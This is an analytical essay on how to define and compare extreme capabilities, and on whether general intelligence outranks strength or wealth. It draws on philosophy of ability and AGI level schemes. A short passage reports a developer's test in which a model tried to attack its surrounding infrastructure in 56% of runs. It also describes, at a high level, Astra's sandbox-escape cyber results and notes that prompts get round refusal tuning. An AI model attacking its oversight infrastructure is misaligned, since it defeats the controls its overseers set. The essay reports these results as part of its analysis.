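# Extreme capability: how to define it, and whether general intelligence is the most extreme one

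## The question, and what it means for an agent to have a capability

General intelligence is cognitive ability that works across many kinds of task. An agent is anything that chooses actions and whose choices affect what happens, such as an animal, a person, an organisation or an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Many writers on the future of AI hold that general intelligence is unlike any other capability because an agent can use it to gain control over other forces. For example, oxen are stronger than farmers, but farmers use them to plough. If this pattern holds without limit, intelligence can become more extreme than strength, speed or wealth, because an agent with enough of it can use the strength, speed and wealth of others for its own ends.

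*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) sets out to challenge the view that general intelligence is a "meta-capability", meaning a capability that helps its owner acquire others. Sharp teeth are not a meta-capability, for example, because they do not help a wolf learn to navigate. Klotz doubts that intelligence has proved useful for the survival of species.

Forecasters need to know whether general intelligence is the most extreme capability. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition covers only cognition, not resources such as armies, money or factories. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay, breaks Bostrom's argument into separate premises, which is useful even to readers who reject the essay's criticisms. One premise is that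 people will probably build a superintelligence within decades or centuries. Another is that some superintelligent agent would then probably gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that no power on Earth could stop it from doing as it pleased.

Even if the premise about cognition is certain, it does not by itself support a forecast about power. A forecaster also needs the claim that enough intelligence wins control over whatever stands in its way, or at least a version of that claim that covers the opponents and the period she has in mind. The essay further argues that Bostrom shifts between three senses of "intelligence" in his argument, so the quality he expects machines to have may not be the one that would win them control.

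The claim that general intelligence is the most extreme capability raises a question of meaning and a question of fact. The first is what makes one capability more extreme than another, when strength is measured in newtons, wealth in dollars and intelligence in no agreed unit. The second is whether intelligence goes further than other capabilities once a scale is fixed. Answering either question requires knowing what a capability is, which takes some care to define.

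### What an agent would do if it tried

A capability is roughly what an agent would reliably achieve if it tried, given stated resources and surroundings. Philosophers call the core of this idea the conditional analysis of ability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) quotes Hume for an early version. The simplest form is that S has the ability to A if and only if S would A if S tried to A.

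The simple form has well-known problem cases. Keith Lehrer imagined a person with a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, so he passes the test, but he cannot bring himself to choose to, so he seems unable to take one. The reverse happens when a good golfer tries to hole an easy putt and misses. She fails the test, though she surely can hole putts like that.

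In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt the analysis to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models extend a text one fragment (a "token") at a time. Harding and Sharadin take no position on whether such a model is an agent in any rich sense. They want an account that fits how people already judge ability, and their example is a man named Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

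Kevin might get one vase right by luck, so he has to be tested on many. Harding and Sharadin make the same point with an imaginary program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token at random. On some lucky run, UNIFORM would give the same answer as a language model, but nobody would conclude that UNIFORM can do arithmetic. Kevin might also fail in bad light even though he has the skill, just as a language model may fail at a question in one wording and succeed in another. Or he might be right every time only because he has memorised these particular vases, or because he is sorting worn vases from well-kept ones and the worn ones happen to be the fakes.

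Their definition is meant to meet all of these requirements. An evaluator first decides what counts as doing X by choosing a set of tasks and a standard of success. The model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions (such as the wording of the prompt and the rule for choosing among likely tokens), the following holds reliably across the tasks: if the best explanation of the model's output is that the output aims at X, then the model succeeds at X.

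The clause about explanation takes the place of "trying". It ascribes no will or desire to the model, and Harding and Sharadin do not much mind whether that word fits. Their test is behavioural. The output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to X, and stay the same when she changes something that does not. Suppose she asks a model for 23 + 34. If the model is adding, it will answer 57, give a different number when 24 replaces 23, and answer 57 again when asked for "the sum of 23 and 34". Now suppose she first instructs the model to output 57 whatever question follows. The answer to 23 + 34 is still right, but replacing 23 with 24 leaves it unchanged. The model is following the instruction, so its output is no evidence about whether it can add. A wrong answer can still count as a genuine attempt, so the test can distinguish a model that cannot add from one that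 is doing something else.

Harding and Sharadin propose that an evaluator run many tasks under several sets of background conditions, discard the outputs that fail the test for trying, and measure the success rate among the rest. A high raw score can mislead. They cite work by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early language model that scored well on a test of logical inference largely through shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on new examples where the shortcuts gave wrong answers. A low score can also mislead. Developers tune models on human preferences so that they decline harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly changes how often a model tries and has little effect on how well it does when it tries. They reason that such tuning alters the model only slightly, that further tuning easily undoes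 it, and that clever prompts get around it.

The same distinction explains how two common prompting methods differ. Putting a few solved examples before a question helps the model try the right task. Asking it to reason in steps makes it more likely to succeed once it is trying.

How good is the test? It has limits, several of which Harding and Sharadin name themselves:

- It cannot tell apart two capabilities that would produce the same behaviour under all conditions, such as understanding a sentence and being sensitive to which words tend to occur together. For that, researchers would have to look at the computation inside the model.
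- In translation, nearly any change to the input matters, so one half of the test has nothing to work with.
- If only a handful of outputs pass as attempts, success among them proves little.
- Suppose that tuning worked perfectly and no prompt could ever get a model to try to write hate speech. It might still be true that it would succeed if it tried, yet most people would want to call it unable.

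The last of these raises the same problem as Lehrer's red sweets example. Harding and Sharadin point to a fix from Mandelkern and colleagues, who require that some suitable action be practically available to the agent. For a language model, one can interpret availability as the probability that the model produces the relevant text at all.

The definition requires only that some favourable set of background conditions exist. One good set-up is therefore enough to prove that a model can do X, but a better prompt could always overturn a claim that it cannot. So Harding and Sharadin think that a fair comparison between two models gives each its own best conditions, since identical conditions may suit one and hamper the other.

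### Opportunity, reliability and range

An agent can have a general ability to do something without being able to do it in its current circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from any court. She has the *general* ability to serve but lacks the *specific* ability, which also requires a ball, a racquet and somewhere to stand. Harding and Sharadin treat a language model behind a perfect content filter in much the same way. The model keeps its general ability to write the forbidden text, but the combination of model and filter lacks that ability.

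The distinction between ability and opportunity matters for the question of intelligence and control. An AI system on a sealed computer might be able to run a company but have no company to run. Anyone forecasting that it will control something has to predict that it will have the opportunity as well as the ability, unless the ability in question is the ability to create opportunities, in which case the forecaster should say so and defend that claim.

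Kittle, in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, warns that writers on free will sometimes confuse this contrast with another. An ability can be general because an agent has it even without the opportunity to use it, or because it covers a wide range of circumstances. If the tennis player could serve only on a well-kept court with no wind and no distractions, she would still have that ability while sitting at home, but it would be general only in the first sense.

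*Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness* (Kikkert 2022) distinguishes two ways in which an ability can be robust. An agent has *local control* over an act if she would still succeed if things were slightly different, and the more that would have to change before she failed, the more control she has. *Global availability* is the variety of circumstances in which she can perform the act at all. A learner driver may have control when parking in a quiet street but be unable to park almost anywhere else. The reverse is true of rolling less than six with a fair die, which almost anyone can do almost anywhere but nobody can control.

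It follows that one agent can be more able than another in some cases and less able in others. Kikkert imagines a surgeon who succeeds more often than a colleague across patients in general, but less often with patients of one type. We can't say which surgeon is better until we specify the patients.

A small difference in reliability on short tasks can make a large difference on long ones, because long tasks consist of many short ones. Kikkert considers a translator who runs a small risk of error at each sentence. If she gets each sentence right with probability 0.99, and the errors are independent, then the probability that she translates a text of 300 sentences without error is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 0.999 per sentence, it is about 74%. Kikkert draws a stricter conclusion from cases like this, that to exercise an ability an agent must succeed in *all* the very nearest alternatives to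 the actual situation, not just in most of them. *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility* sets a more lenient standard for having an ability, by which two golfers may both be able to hole a putt even though one is more likely to miss.

Neither reliability nor range has a natural cut-off. How much reliability is enough depends on the stakes, and Harding and Sharadin remark that for a harmful capability, a single situation in which the model succeeds may be cause for concern. As for range, people usually have normal circumstances in mind. They say a batter can hit fastballs even though he would miss them in the dark. This works well enough for people and familiar tasks, but *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* argues that "normal circumstances" are hard to specify for AI systems. That seems right, because users can type anything into a general-purpose language model, and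 there is no equivalent of the rules and century of games that show what is normal for a batter.

### Three settings

A capability claim is unfinished until someone has stated where the agent ends, what resources it has, and what surroundings it acts in.

The setting people most often leave out is where the agent ends. The agent might be a person alone, a person with tools, or a firm. For an AI system, it might be one running program, that program together with the software it can call, or a thousand copies working on the same problem, which we could count as one agent or a thousand. Harding and Sharadin define a language model narrowly as its trained parameters and architecture. They treat everything else as background, including the component that cuts text into tokens and any external system that runs the code the model writes. They admit that this choice is largely a convention, and suggest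 as a rule of thumb that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations may count as part of the model. When the added machinery becomes very elaborate, they prefer to call the result a new model. They also separate claims about models from claims about users. For example, an inexperienced programmer may be able to create malware *using* a model that cannot create malware by itself.

*Extended Intelligence* (2022) takes a much looser view of what it means for an agent to have a capability. It argues that intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks and that this disposition is grounded partly in things outside the agent, so intelligence belongs to agents in contexts rather than to agents alone.

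The other two settings are the agent's resources and its surroundings. Resources include time, money, energy and computing power. Surroundings include the physical objects within reach, the rules in force, and the actions of other agents, some of whom may be trying to stop the agent.

When we compare intelligence with another force, we can easily favour intelligence without noticing, through how we define the agent and its resources. An unarmed human loses to a bear, but a human with a rifle usually wins. Making that rifle took an industry and centuries of metallurgy. If the agent is one human, the rifle is a resource, and much of the victory is due to it. If the agent is the whole society that made the rifle, we can credit the victory to intelligence, but it is the intelligence of very many people over a long time, so the case shows little about what one very clever individual could do.

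One example is asking a language model to factor a newly generated 120-digit number that is the product of two 60-digit primes. This is a good test because luck and memory cannot help, and anyone can check the answer by multiplying. By rough estimates, good public software needs tens of processor-hours, or more than a hundred trillion machine operations, to factor a number this size.

| Where the agent ends | Resources | Surroundings | Result |
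|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | One minute | It can only write text | Fails |
| Model alone | One day | It can only write text | Fails: at 100 tokens a second it writes 8.64 million tokens, far too few for the job |
| Model with a code interpreter | One minute on a 32-core server | Factoring software installed | Fails: it starts the right program and runs out of time |
| Model with a code interpreter | One day on the same server | Factoring software installed | Succeeds |
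| Model with a code interpreter | One day on the same server | No such software and no network | Succeeds only if the model can write an efficient factoring program itself |

Suppose a model can factor 120-digit numbers only when it has both a code interpreter and an extra day to work. Its trained parameters are the same with or without them, so two people who disagree about whether "the model can factor 120-digit numbers" may have seen the same system and disagree only about the settings. The extra day doesn't help without the interpreter, and the interpreter isn't enough without the extra day, so their contributions can't simply be added together.

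The bare model can do the task under Harding and Sharadin's definition, since there are background conditions under which it tries and succeeds. This is defensible but generous, because the installed software does most of the difficult mathematics. Their requirement that the model be trying rules out crude cheats, such as a prompt that contains the answer, but it doesn't settle how much of a success is due to the model and how much to a powerful tool. A simple check is to keep the tools and swap the model. If a much weaker model also succeeds with the software installed, the tool accounts for most of the result. If only the stronger model succeeds when it has to write the program itself, that difference is due to the model.

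### Is intelligence in the agent at all?

Klotz observes that the usual definitions of intelligence, though they disagree about much, all assume it is a property that a system has regardless of context. He objects to this assumption and proposes treating intelligence as "situative", meaning that to call a system intelligent is to judge how it handles particular situations. He describes this judgement as a thick evaluation, the philosophers' term for one that both describes and appraises, as calling someone "brave" does. It would follow that nobody can assess the value of intelligence in the abstract.

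*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) takes a similar view. It recommends Attard-Frost's account of intelligence as "value-laden cognitive performance" that agents, their environments and the people who measure them produce together. *Extended Intelligence* concludes that intelligence is bound to contexts, particular to tasks, and incommensurable, meaning that no single scale ranks all cases of it. If that is correct, the claim that intelligence can go further than strength or wealth has a conceptual problem, because there is no single scale for measuring how far intelligence goes.

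A defender of capabilities can accept most of this and include the situation in the claim. "This system is intelligent" becomes "this system succeeds at X, at such a rate, in situations of this kind, with these resources". Chemists treat solubility the same way. Sugar dissolves in water but not in oil, so they name the solvent rather than conclude that solubility is only a judgement about sugar's behaviour. Philosophers of ability also do this. Kikkert discusses an archer, Artemis, who hits the one practice target that a jealous god has not bewitched, and concludes that she has exercised the ability to hit targets, but not the ability to hit targets in bewitched surroundings. Harding and Sharadin likewise allow for abilities specific to a deployment. For example, a version of Kevin who has memorised every vase that one auction house will ever show him can detect forgeries there, but may be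 unable to detect them anywhere else.

The reply works against the view that capabilities are merely in the eye of the judge, because once someone has fixed the task, the standard of success and the situation, whether the system would succeed is a matter of fact. But two parts of the objection remain. First, someone has to choose the task and the standard, and that choice expresses the chooser's values. Second, and more seriously for the claim about control, indexing replaces a single property with a long list of small facts, while the claim is about the total. If one agent does at least as well as another in every situation and better in some, it ranks higher however one adds up the list. Otherwise the ranking depends on how much weight each situation gets. Klotz, for example, gives weight to survival over hundreds of millions of years, and by that measure horseshoe crabs rank well above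 humans.

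## Four ways to define an extreme capability

Even when the task, resources and surroundings are fixed, we still have to decide how well an agent must perform for its capability to count as extreme. Writers on AI use at least four measures: the agent's rank in a group, its distance beyond that group, its closeness to the best possible performance, and the size of the consequences it could bring about. These measures often give different results, and people who call a capability extreme seldom say which one they mean.

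### Rank

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, sort AI systems into "Levels of AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Their levels compare a system with people:

| Level | What the system has to do | Example with a narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Nothing | Calculator software |
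| 1. Emerging | Equal or slightly beat an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program |
| 2. Competent | Reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and other voice assistants |
| 3. Expert | Reach the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker |
| 4. Exceptional | Reach the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
| 5. Superhuman | Outperform all humans | AlphaFold (protein structure), Stockfish (chess) |

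Morris and colleagues also label each system's breadth as narrow or general. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI may be superhuman at a few. They hesitate to put a percentage on "most", but they expect it to be very high and probably short of 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. A general system at Level 5 is an artificial superintelligence (ASI).

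The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system that writes English is compared only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. METR, which tests AI systems, uses percentiles the same way when it describes superintelligence as more capable at intellectual tasks than 100% of skilled humans.

Other definitions compare AI with different groups of people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions and with the same tools as the AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts AGI at roughly the level of the median human and reserves ASI for systems that far surpass this level across virtually all domains. The breadth requirement excludes AlphaFold and AlphaGo. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) sets a much higher bar by requiring superintelligence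 to perform intellectual feats that no human *or collection of humans* can. A system could outperform any individual living engineer and still not match a firm that employs ten thousand of them.

The main weakness of rank is that it doesn't measure the margin. A program slightly better than the best human and one a million times better are both at Level 5.

### Distance

A distance definition measures how far the agent has gone beyond the group. The clearest examples come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from how far top human performers are ahead of the median professional. To count as an ASI, a system has to be ahead of those top performers by twice that gap in nearly all cognitive tasks. A narrower milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, uses the same rule with the top and median researchers at the company that builds the AI.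 Another milestone, the "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI", requires no lead, only that the system be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), still uses ASI and the expert-dominating milestone.

The meaning of "twice the gap" depends on the unit. The original version of *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) counted doublings in the value of a researcher's work. Suppose the median researcher's work is worth 1 and the top researcher's is worth 4. That ratio is close to the August update's estimate for "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

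- In raw units the gap is 3. Twice that is 6, so the superintelligent researcher has to reach 10.
- In doublings the gap is 2. Twice that is 4 doublings above the top, so the superintelligent researcher has to reach 4 × 2⁴ = 64.

So "twice the gap" could mean ten times the median researcher or sixty-four times. The current version replaces doublings with standard deviations (SDs), which measure how far a value lies from the middle of a distribution relative to its spread. The forecasters find what percentile the AI would occupy among humans, look up how many SDs above the median that percentile is on a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and call the result *s*. The condition for a superintelligent researcher is then

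s(AI) − s(top human) = 2 × [s(top human) − s(median human)].

The median is 0, so the AI needs three times the top human's score. If the top researcher is one in a hundred, she is about 2.3 SDs above the median and the AI has to reach about 7 SDs. On a normal curve, roughly one person in 700 billion is that good, and fewer people than that have ever lived. The AI Futures Project therefore imagines drawing an unlimited number of researchers from the process that produced the real ones, for example from parallel Earths. SDs and doublings give the same answer if the value of research follows a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm is normal), but otherwise they can differ a lot.

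The bar also rises with the size of the group. If the top human is one in a million, she is about 4.8 SDs above the median and the bar rises to about 14 SDs. To avoid setting a lower bar for small professions than for large ones, the forecasters define the median professional for ASI as what the median would be if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admission test, had trained for the job.

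*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) divides an AI's average lead over a panel of experts on a family of tasks by the standard error of that lead, and counts a result of 2 or more as superhuman on that family. The result mostly measures how certain the lead is rather than how large it is, because the standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Suppose the AI leads by 0.01 on average, and the lead varies from task to task with an SD of 0.1. With 100 tasks the result is 1 and the AI fails. With 400 tasks and the same average lead, the result is 2 and it passes.

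### Closeness to the best possible performance

An agent can also be extreme because little or nothing could do better. If *q* is its score, *q₀* is a starting point such as random play, and *q\** is the best score possible, then its closeness is

(q − q₀) / (q\* − q₀),

which runs from 0 at the starting point to 1 at the ceiling. Engineers rate heat engines in this way. An engine that works between 600 and 300 kelvins can turn at most half of its heat into work, so one that manages 40% has reached 80% of what physics allows. Game theorists do something similar when they call a game solved. In AI, the Legg-Hutter score, an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, has a maximum in principle, and the AI Futures Project's simulations end with AI systems levelling off at "the limits of intelligence".

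Comparing a system with the best possible performance has the advantage of needing no human reference group, but the best possible performance is often unknown. For example, Stockfish beats every human at chess, but nobody has worked out perfect play from the opening position, so how close Stockfish comes to it is uncertain.

Differences between scores near the maximum can also look smaller than they are. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 per sentence give very different chances of a flawless long text, as Kikkert's translator example shows.

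### Size of the consequences

The last definition is based on the effects an agent could cause, regardless of how it compares with others. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) uses "extreme" for risks that would be extremely large in scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage. It also includes severe disruption of the social and political order, such as war between states or the widespread loss of power by governments and publics.

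They add that the harm should be large even relative to the scale of deployment. Cars, for example, kill over a million people a year, but there are more than a billion vehicles, so the harm per vehicle is very small.

Shevlane and colleagues separate a model's *capability* to cause harm from its *propensity* to do so. As a rule of thumb, they treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful aims of its own. This assumption serves the same purpose as "if it tried" in the general definition of a capability. Their list of dangerous capabilities includes cyber-offence, persuasion, political strategy, weapons acquisition and long-horizon planning. They leave out generally useful capabilities, such as understanding text, even though these may matter for every item on the list. They also expect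 the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities, some of which a user or hired workers might supply, so it can be hard to say which single capability counts as extreme.

AI developers turn this idea into thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a level called Critical. In cybersecurity a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

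- It can find previously unknown security flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, with no human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, working from nothing more than a broad goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model then in development. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, made Astra the first model OpenAI has designated Critical. The evidence came from benchmarks and expert assessments. In one assessment, Astra built a chain of attacks on a hardened browser. When the browser opened a web page, the attack broke out of its protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. In another, Astra combined several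 flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control.

Both Critical conditions describe tasks rather than deaths or financial losses, so someone has to infer the harm. They also don't require a model to outperform people. Teams of human experts also find zero-days in browsers and chain them together, so a model could reach Critical without being superhuman at anything.

Astra's results also show why capability and propensity need separate tests. OpenAI set traps in a simulated version of a cyber evaluation, with safeguards switched off, to see whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker model, tried to attack it in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. These are the developer's own tests, under one set of conditions, but the more capable model behaved better in them. We therefore cannot tell from a Critical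 rating alone how much harm to expect.

### Six test cases

Shevlane and colleagues focus on harm, but their measure can also cover good or neutral consequences of similar size. With that extension, all four definitions apply to things unrelated to AI.

| Case | Rank | Distance | Closeness to best possible | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect tic-tac-toe player | No: many adults tie | No: the lead is zero | Yes: nothing could do better | No |
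| Pocket calculator | Yes, at arithmetic | Yes, in speed | Yes for accuracy, no for speed | No |
| Cheetah | Yes among land animals, no among all animals | Depends on the unit | Depends on which rivals are allowed | No |
| Cyanobacteria | Yes against people, trivially | Undefined: people score zero | No | Yes in total, no per cell |
| Official who can order a nuclear launch | Yes among all people, no among others with that authority | Large or zero, for the same reason | Yes, if subordinates obey | Yes |
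| Lottery winner | No | No | No | No |

*Tic-tac-toe.* A perfect player never loses, but neither does a careful adult, so their games always end in a draw. People can reach perfect play, so it gives no lead over them. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) requires a superhuman AGI to do better than a rational human player in at least one game and never to do worse in any. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can meet only the second condition. Its percentile also depends on how ties are counted. If half of all skilled players are perfect, it is at the 100th percentile when ties count in its favour and the 50th when they count against it.

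*The calculator.* Morris and colleagues put calculator software at Level 0 because they do not regard it as AI. At arithmetic alone, though, it beats everyone. A calculator multiplies two four-digit numbers in a fraction of a second, much faster than a champion mental calculator. It is perfectly accurate for sums that fit the display, but its speed is nowhere near the best possible, since an ordinary laptop performs billions of operations a second. So whether it is close to the best possible depends on whether the task is only to get the right answer or also to get it fast.

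The cheetah is the fastest land animal, running at about 26 metres per second, possibly a little faster. But a diving peregrine falcon is about three times as fast, and the cheetah's speed is ordinary for its species. Suppose a typical adult human sprints at 6.5 metres per second. Usain Bolt reached about 12.3, which is 5.8 faster. The distance rule sets the threshold at twice that gap above Bolt's speed, or 23.9 metres per second, so the cheetah passes. But Bolt is also 1.89 times as fast as the typical adult. If we use ratios, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did, the threshold is 12.3 × 1.89², or about 44 metres per second, and the cheetah fails. With the AI Futures Project's current method, it passes again, by an infinite margin, if we assume that no human body on any parallel Earth could run that fast.

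*Cyanobacteria.* These microbes released the oxygen that began to build up in the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago, which made animal life possible and probably killed many organisms that could not tolerate it. Few things have had larger consequences. Yet cyanobacteria are inefficient, turning at most a few per cent of the sunlight that reaches them into stored chemical energy. Comparing them with people is almost meaningless, because people cannot photosynthesise. Morris and colleagues count a system as superhuman if it can do something that no human can do, but by that standard even ordinary grass is superhuman at photosynthesis.

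Cyanobacteria also show a weakness in measuring capability by its consequences. Vast numbers of cells took hundreds of millions of years to fill the atmosphere with oxygen, so the effect was small relative to the scale of deployment. The cells weren't aiming for this result, since oxygen was a waste product. A capability is what an agent would reliably achieve *if it tried*, so a huge side effect is evidence of huge influence but not of an equally large capability.

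An official who can order a nuclear launch could cause far more than tens of thousands of deaths, even if her intelligence, strength and wealth are average. Her ability is very rare among all people on Earth but ordinary among people with the same authority. Morris and colleagues restrict their reference group in a similar way, to people with the relevant skill. Her ability depends on other people obeying her, and she loses it when she leaves office.

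*The lottery winner.* A ticket in a lottery that draws six numbers out of 49 has one chance in 13,983,816 of winning. The winner has done something that almost nobody else has, but his next ticket has the same chance as anyone else's. He has no capability to win lotteries, so the four yardsticks have nothing to measure. With a hundred million dollars, though, he can buy things that most people can't, and he ranks high in wealth. But that is a thousandth of a hundred billion dollars, far short of the figures that Shevlane and colleagues use.

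### Actual and potential extremeness

The cheetah and the official are existing agents, but the claim that intelligence is the most extreme capability is mostly about agents that nobody has built yet. A capability is *potentially* extreme if the highest level that any possible agent could reach would count as extreme, even if every existing agent is mediocre at it.

"Possible" can mean at least three things: allowed by physical law, achievable with current technology, or achievable by a given date, such as 2050. For travel over the ground, physical law allows any speed below that of light, about 300 million metres per second, though a vehicle would face severe practical limits long before that. Current technology allows much less. The land speed record, set by a jet-powered car in 1997, is about 341 metres per second. The limit for 2050 would be somewhere in between. The cheetah looks impressive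 only if the limit is what muscle-powered legs can do. In tic-tac-toe, all three meanings give the same limit, because the rules determine the best possible result and no technology can improve on it.

Physical law is the natural bound for the general claim that intelligence can be taken further than any rival capability. But it gives very little help to a forecaster, who can be confident that a level is possible and have almost no idea when anyone will reach it. In *Takeoff Forecast*, for example, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers, without AI help or extra computing power, would need to get from a superintelligent AI researcher to an ASI. Their median was 95 years, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million.

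A forecast therefore needs a date and a statement of what else happens before then. The August update now assumes that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so its dates describe what could happen rather than what the forecasters expect all things considered. The AI Futures Project also fixes the conditions under which a system is judged. To qualify as an ASI, a system has to be able to reach the required level in 95% of American remote jobs if someone placed it in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Otherwise the standard would change as people acquired better tools. Morris and colleagues raise a similar issue with self-driving cars, which they would rather compare with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one who has none.

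We cannot use two of the four definitions, closeness and rank, to find which capability is potentially the *most* extreme. Every capability is potentially extreme by closeness, because the best possible agent at a task achieves the best possible performance by definition. If a capability has headroom, meaning a gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance, then some possible agent outperforms all humans at it, so all capabilities with headroom tie for first by rank. The other two definitions, distance and consequences, require a unit that different capabilities can share.

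### Why "most extreme" needs a common scale

Raw numbers in unrelated units can't show which of two capabilities is more extreme. A cheetah runs at 26 metres per second, and record holders in memory contests have recalled more than 400 digits after hearing them once, at one digit per second. The memory figure is larger, but only because of the units chosen. In millimetres per second, the cheetah's speed is 26,000, and the order reverses.

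Percentiles have no units, but they depend on the comparison group. If 2% of adults play the violin, an average violinist is at the 99th percentile of all adults. On the Morris scale, the same playing would be Competent when compared with violinists and Exceptional when compared with all adults. The choice of group also affects comparisons between capabilities. Almost every adult can walk but few can read music, so the top 10% of people with the skill is about 10% of adults for walking and a much smaller share for reading music.

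Standard deviations also depend on the group and the shape of its distribution. If ordinary adults can repeat 7 digits on average, with an SD of 1.5, a person who recalls 400 digits is over 260 SDs above the mean. By the figures above, Bolt would be nowhere near that far above other runners. But memory champions use special techniques that ordinary adults have never learned, and their lead over other trained memorisers would be modest. The AI Futures Project's method starts from how rare a performance is, so the best of eight billion people scores a little over 6 SDs, whether she is a sprinter or a memoriser. Each method is reasonable, but they give different answers about whether human memory or human running goes further.

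The other option is to convert every capability into outcomes that people care about, such as money, lives saved or goals reached. Morris and colleagues describe two proposals that do roughly this with money. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and Mustafa Suleyman proposed giving an AI $100,000 to see whether it could turn it into $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues object that economic value may miss part of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, and that legal or social reasons may keep an AI from doing valuable work it is capable of. The second objection is easy to answer by asking what the AI *would* earn under stated conditions, but the first is harder because every choice of outcomes leaves something out.

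Measuring capabilities by their outcomes also favours those that affect many outcomes at once. Suppose an agent has 100 goals. Running much faster raises its chance of achieving two of them by 40 percentage points each, which adds 0.8 goals on average. A better memory raises its chance of achieving 50 others by only 3 points each, which adds 1.5. Memory scores higher, although it makes only a small difference to any one goal. But if the two goals that depend on speed both involve escaping from predators, and each matters ten times as much as any other goal, speed is worth 8 and memory is still worth 1.5.

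General intelligence is broad by definition, so it has an advantage on any scale that adds up many outcomes. This is arguably appropriate for predicting which agents will get their way, since getting one's way involves many outcomes. But an agent could score highest on such a scale through small effects on many outcomes, and the claim that intelligence can be taken *further* than strength or wealth is about the size of its effects as well as their number. It would be clearer to report separately how many outcomes a capability affects and how much it can change each one. The official who can order a launch would then score low on breadth and very high on a single terrible outcome, while a brilliant strategist with no army might have the opposite profile.

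## Intelligence, knowledge and power

Intelligence has no standard definition. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about 70 from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Some describe a set of mental skills, others describe success in general, and a few come close to defining intelligence as a form of power. The claim that intelligence gives an agent the most control is a forecast that could turn out false under some of these definitions, but under others it is true by definition and therefore no use for forecasting.

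### What people mean by intelligence

Legg and Hutter, the computer scientists behind the Legg-Hutter score, looked for what definitions of intelligence have in common. They found that most treat it as a property of an agent dealing with its surroundings, connect it with success at some goal, and make it depend on how well the agent copes when goals and surroundings change. They therefore define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which turns this definition into a formula, explains that the agent has to handle possibilities it could not wholly anticipate, so coping with one fully known environment isn't enough.

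Their definition doesn't specify how the agent succeeds, so it applies equally to people, animals and machines. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) argues that such definitions are too broad. Tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, survive freezing and very high pressure, and some viruses infect many host species, but few people would call either intelligent. Chen concludes that success is better seen as a result of intelligence than as its definition. The tardigrade example is weaker than it looks, because a tardigrade achieves only one goal, survival, in many places and would fail at almost every other goal an evaluator could set. But the distinction between intelligence and its results matters a great deal for the question of control.

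François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. ARC Prize, which runs a series of reasoning tests for AI, uses his definition. An evaluator chooses a range of tasks and looks at how much skill a system gains, given its built-in knowledge, how much it practised, and how far the test tasks differ from the ones it practised on. Suppose two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same standard at a new game, one after ten hours of play and the other after ten thousand. By this definition, the faster learner is more intelligent, although they now play equally well. ARC Prize does not measure skill alone because developers can raise a system's skill with unlimited training data, which hides how well it generalises.

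That is a good reason if the aim is to compare learning methods. It is a weaker one for forecasting control, because a program that needed a very large number of examples to learn how to break into computers can still do it.

Psychologists mostly treat intelligence as a set of mental abilities. A statement signed by 52 experts, which Legg and Hutter cite, lists reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. Psychologists estimate these abilities with tests, and E. G. Boring even defined intelligence as whatever the tests measure. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, so one number summarises their scores fairly well. It is less clear that one number can summarise a machine, which may be very good at some of these abilities and very bad at others.

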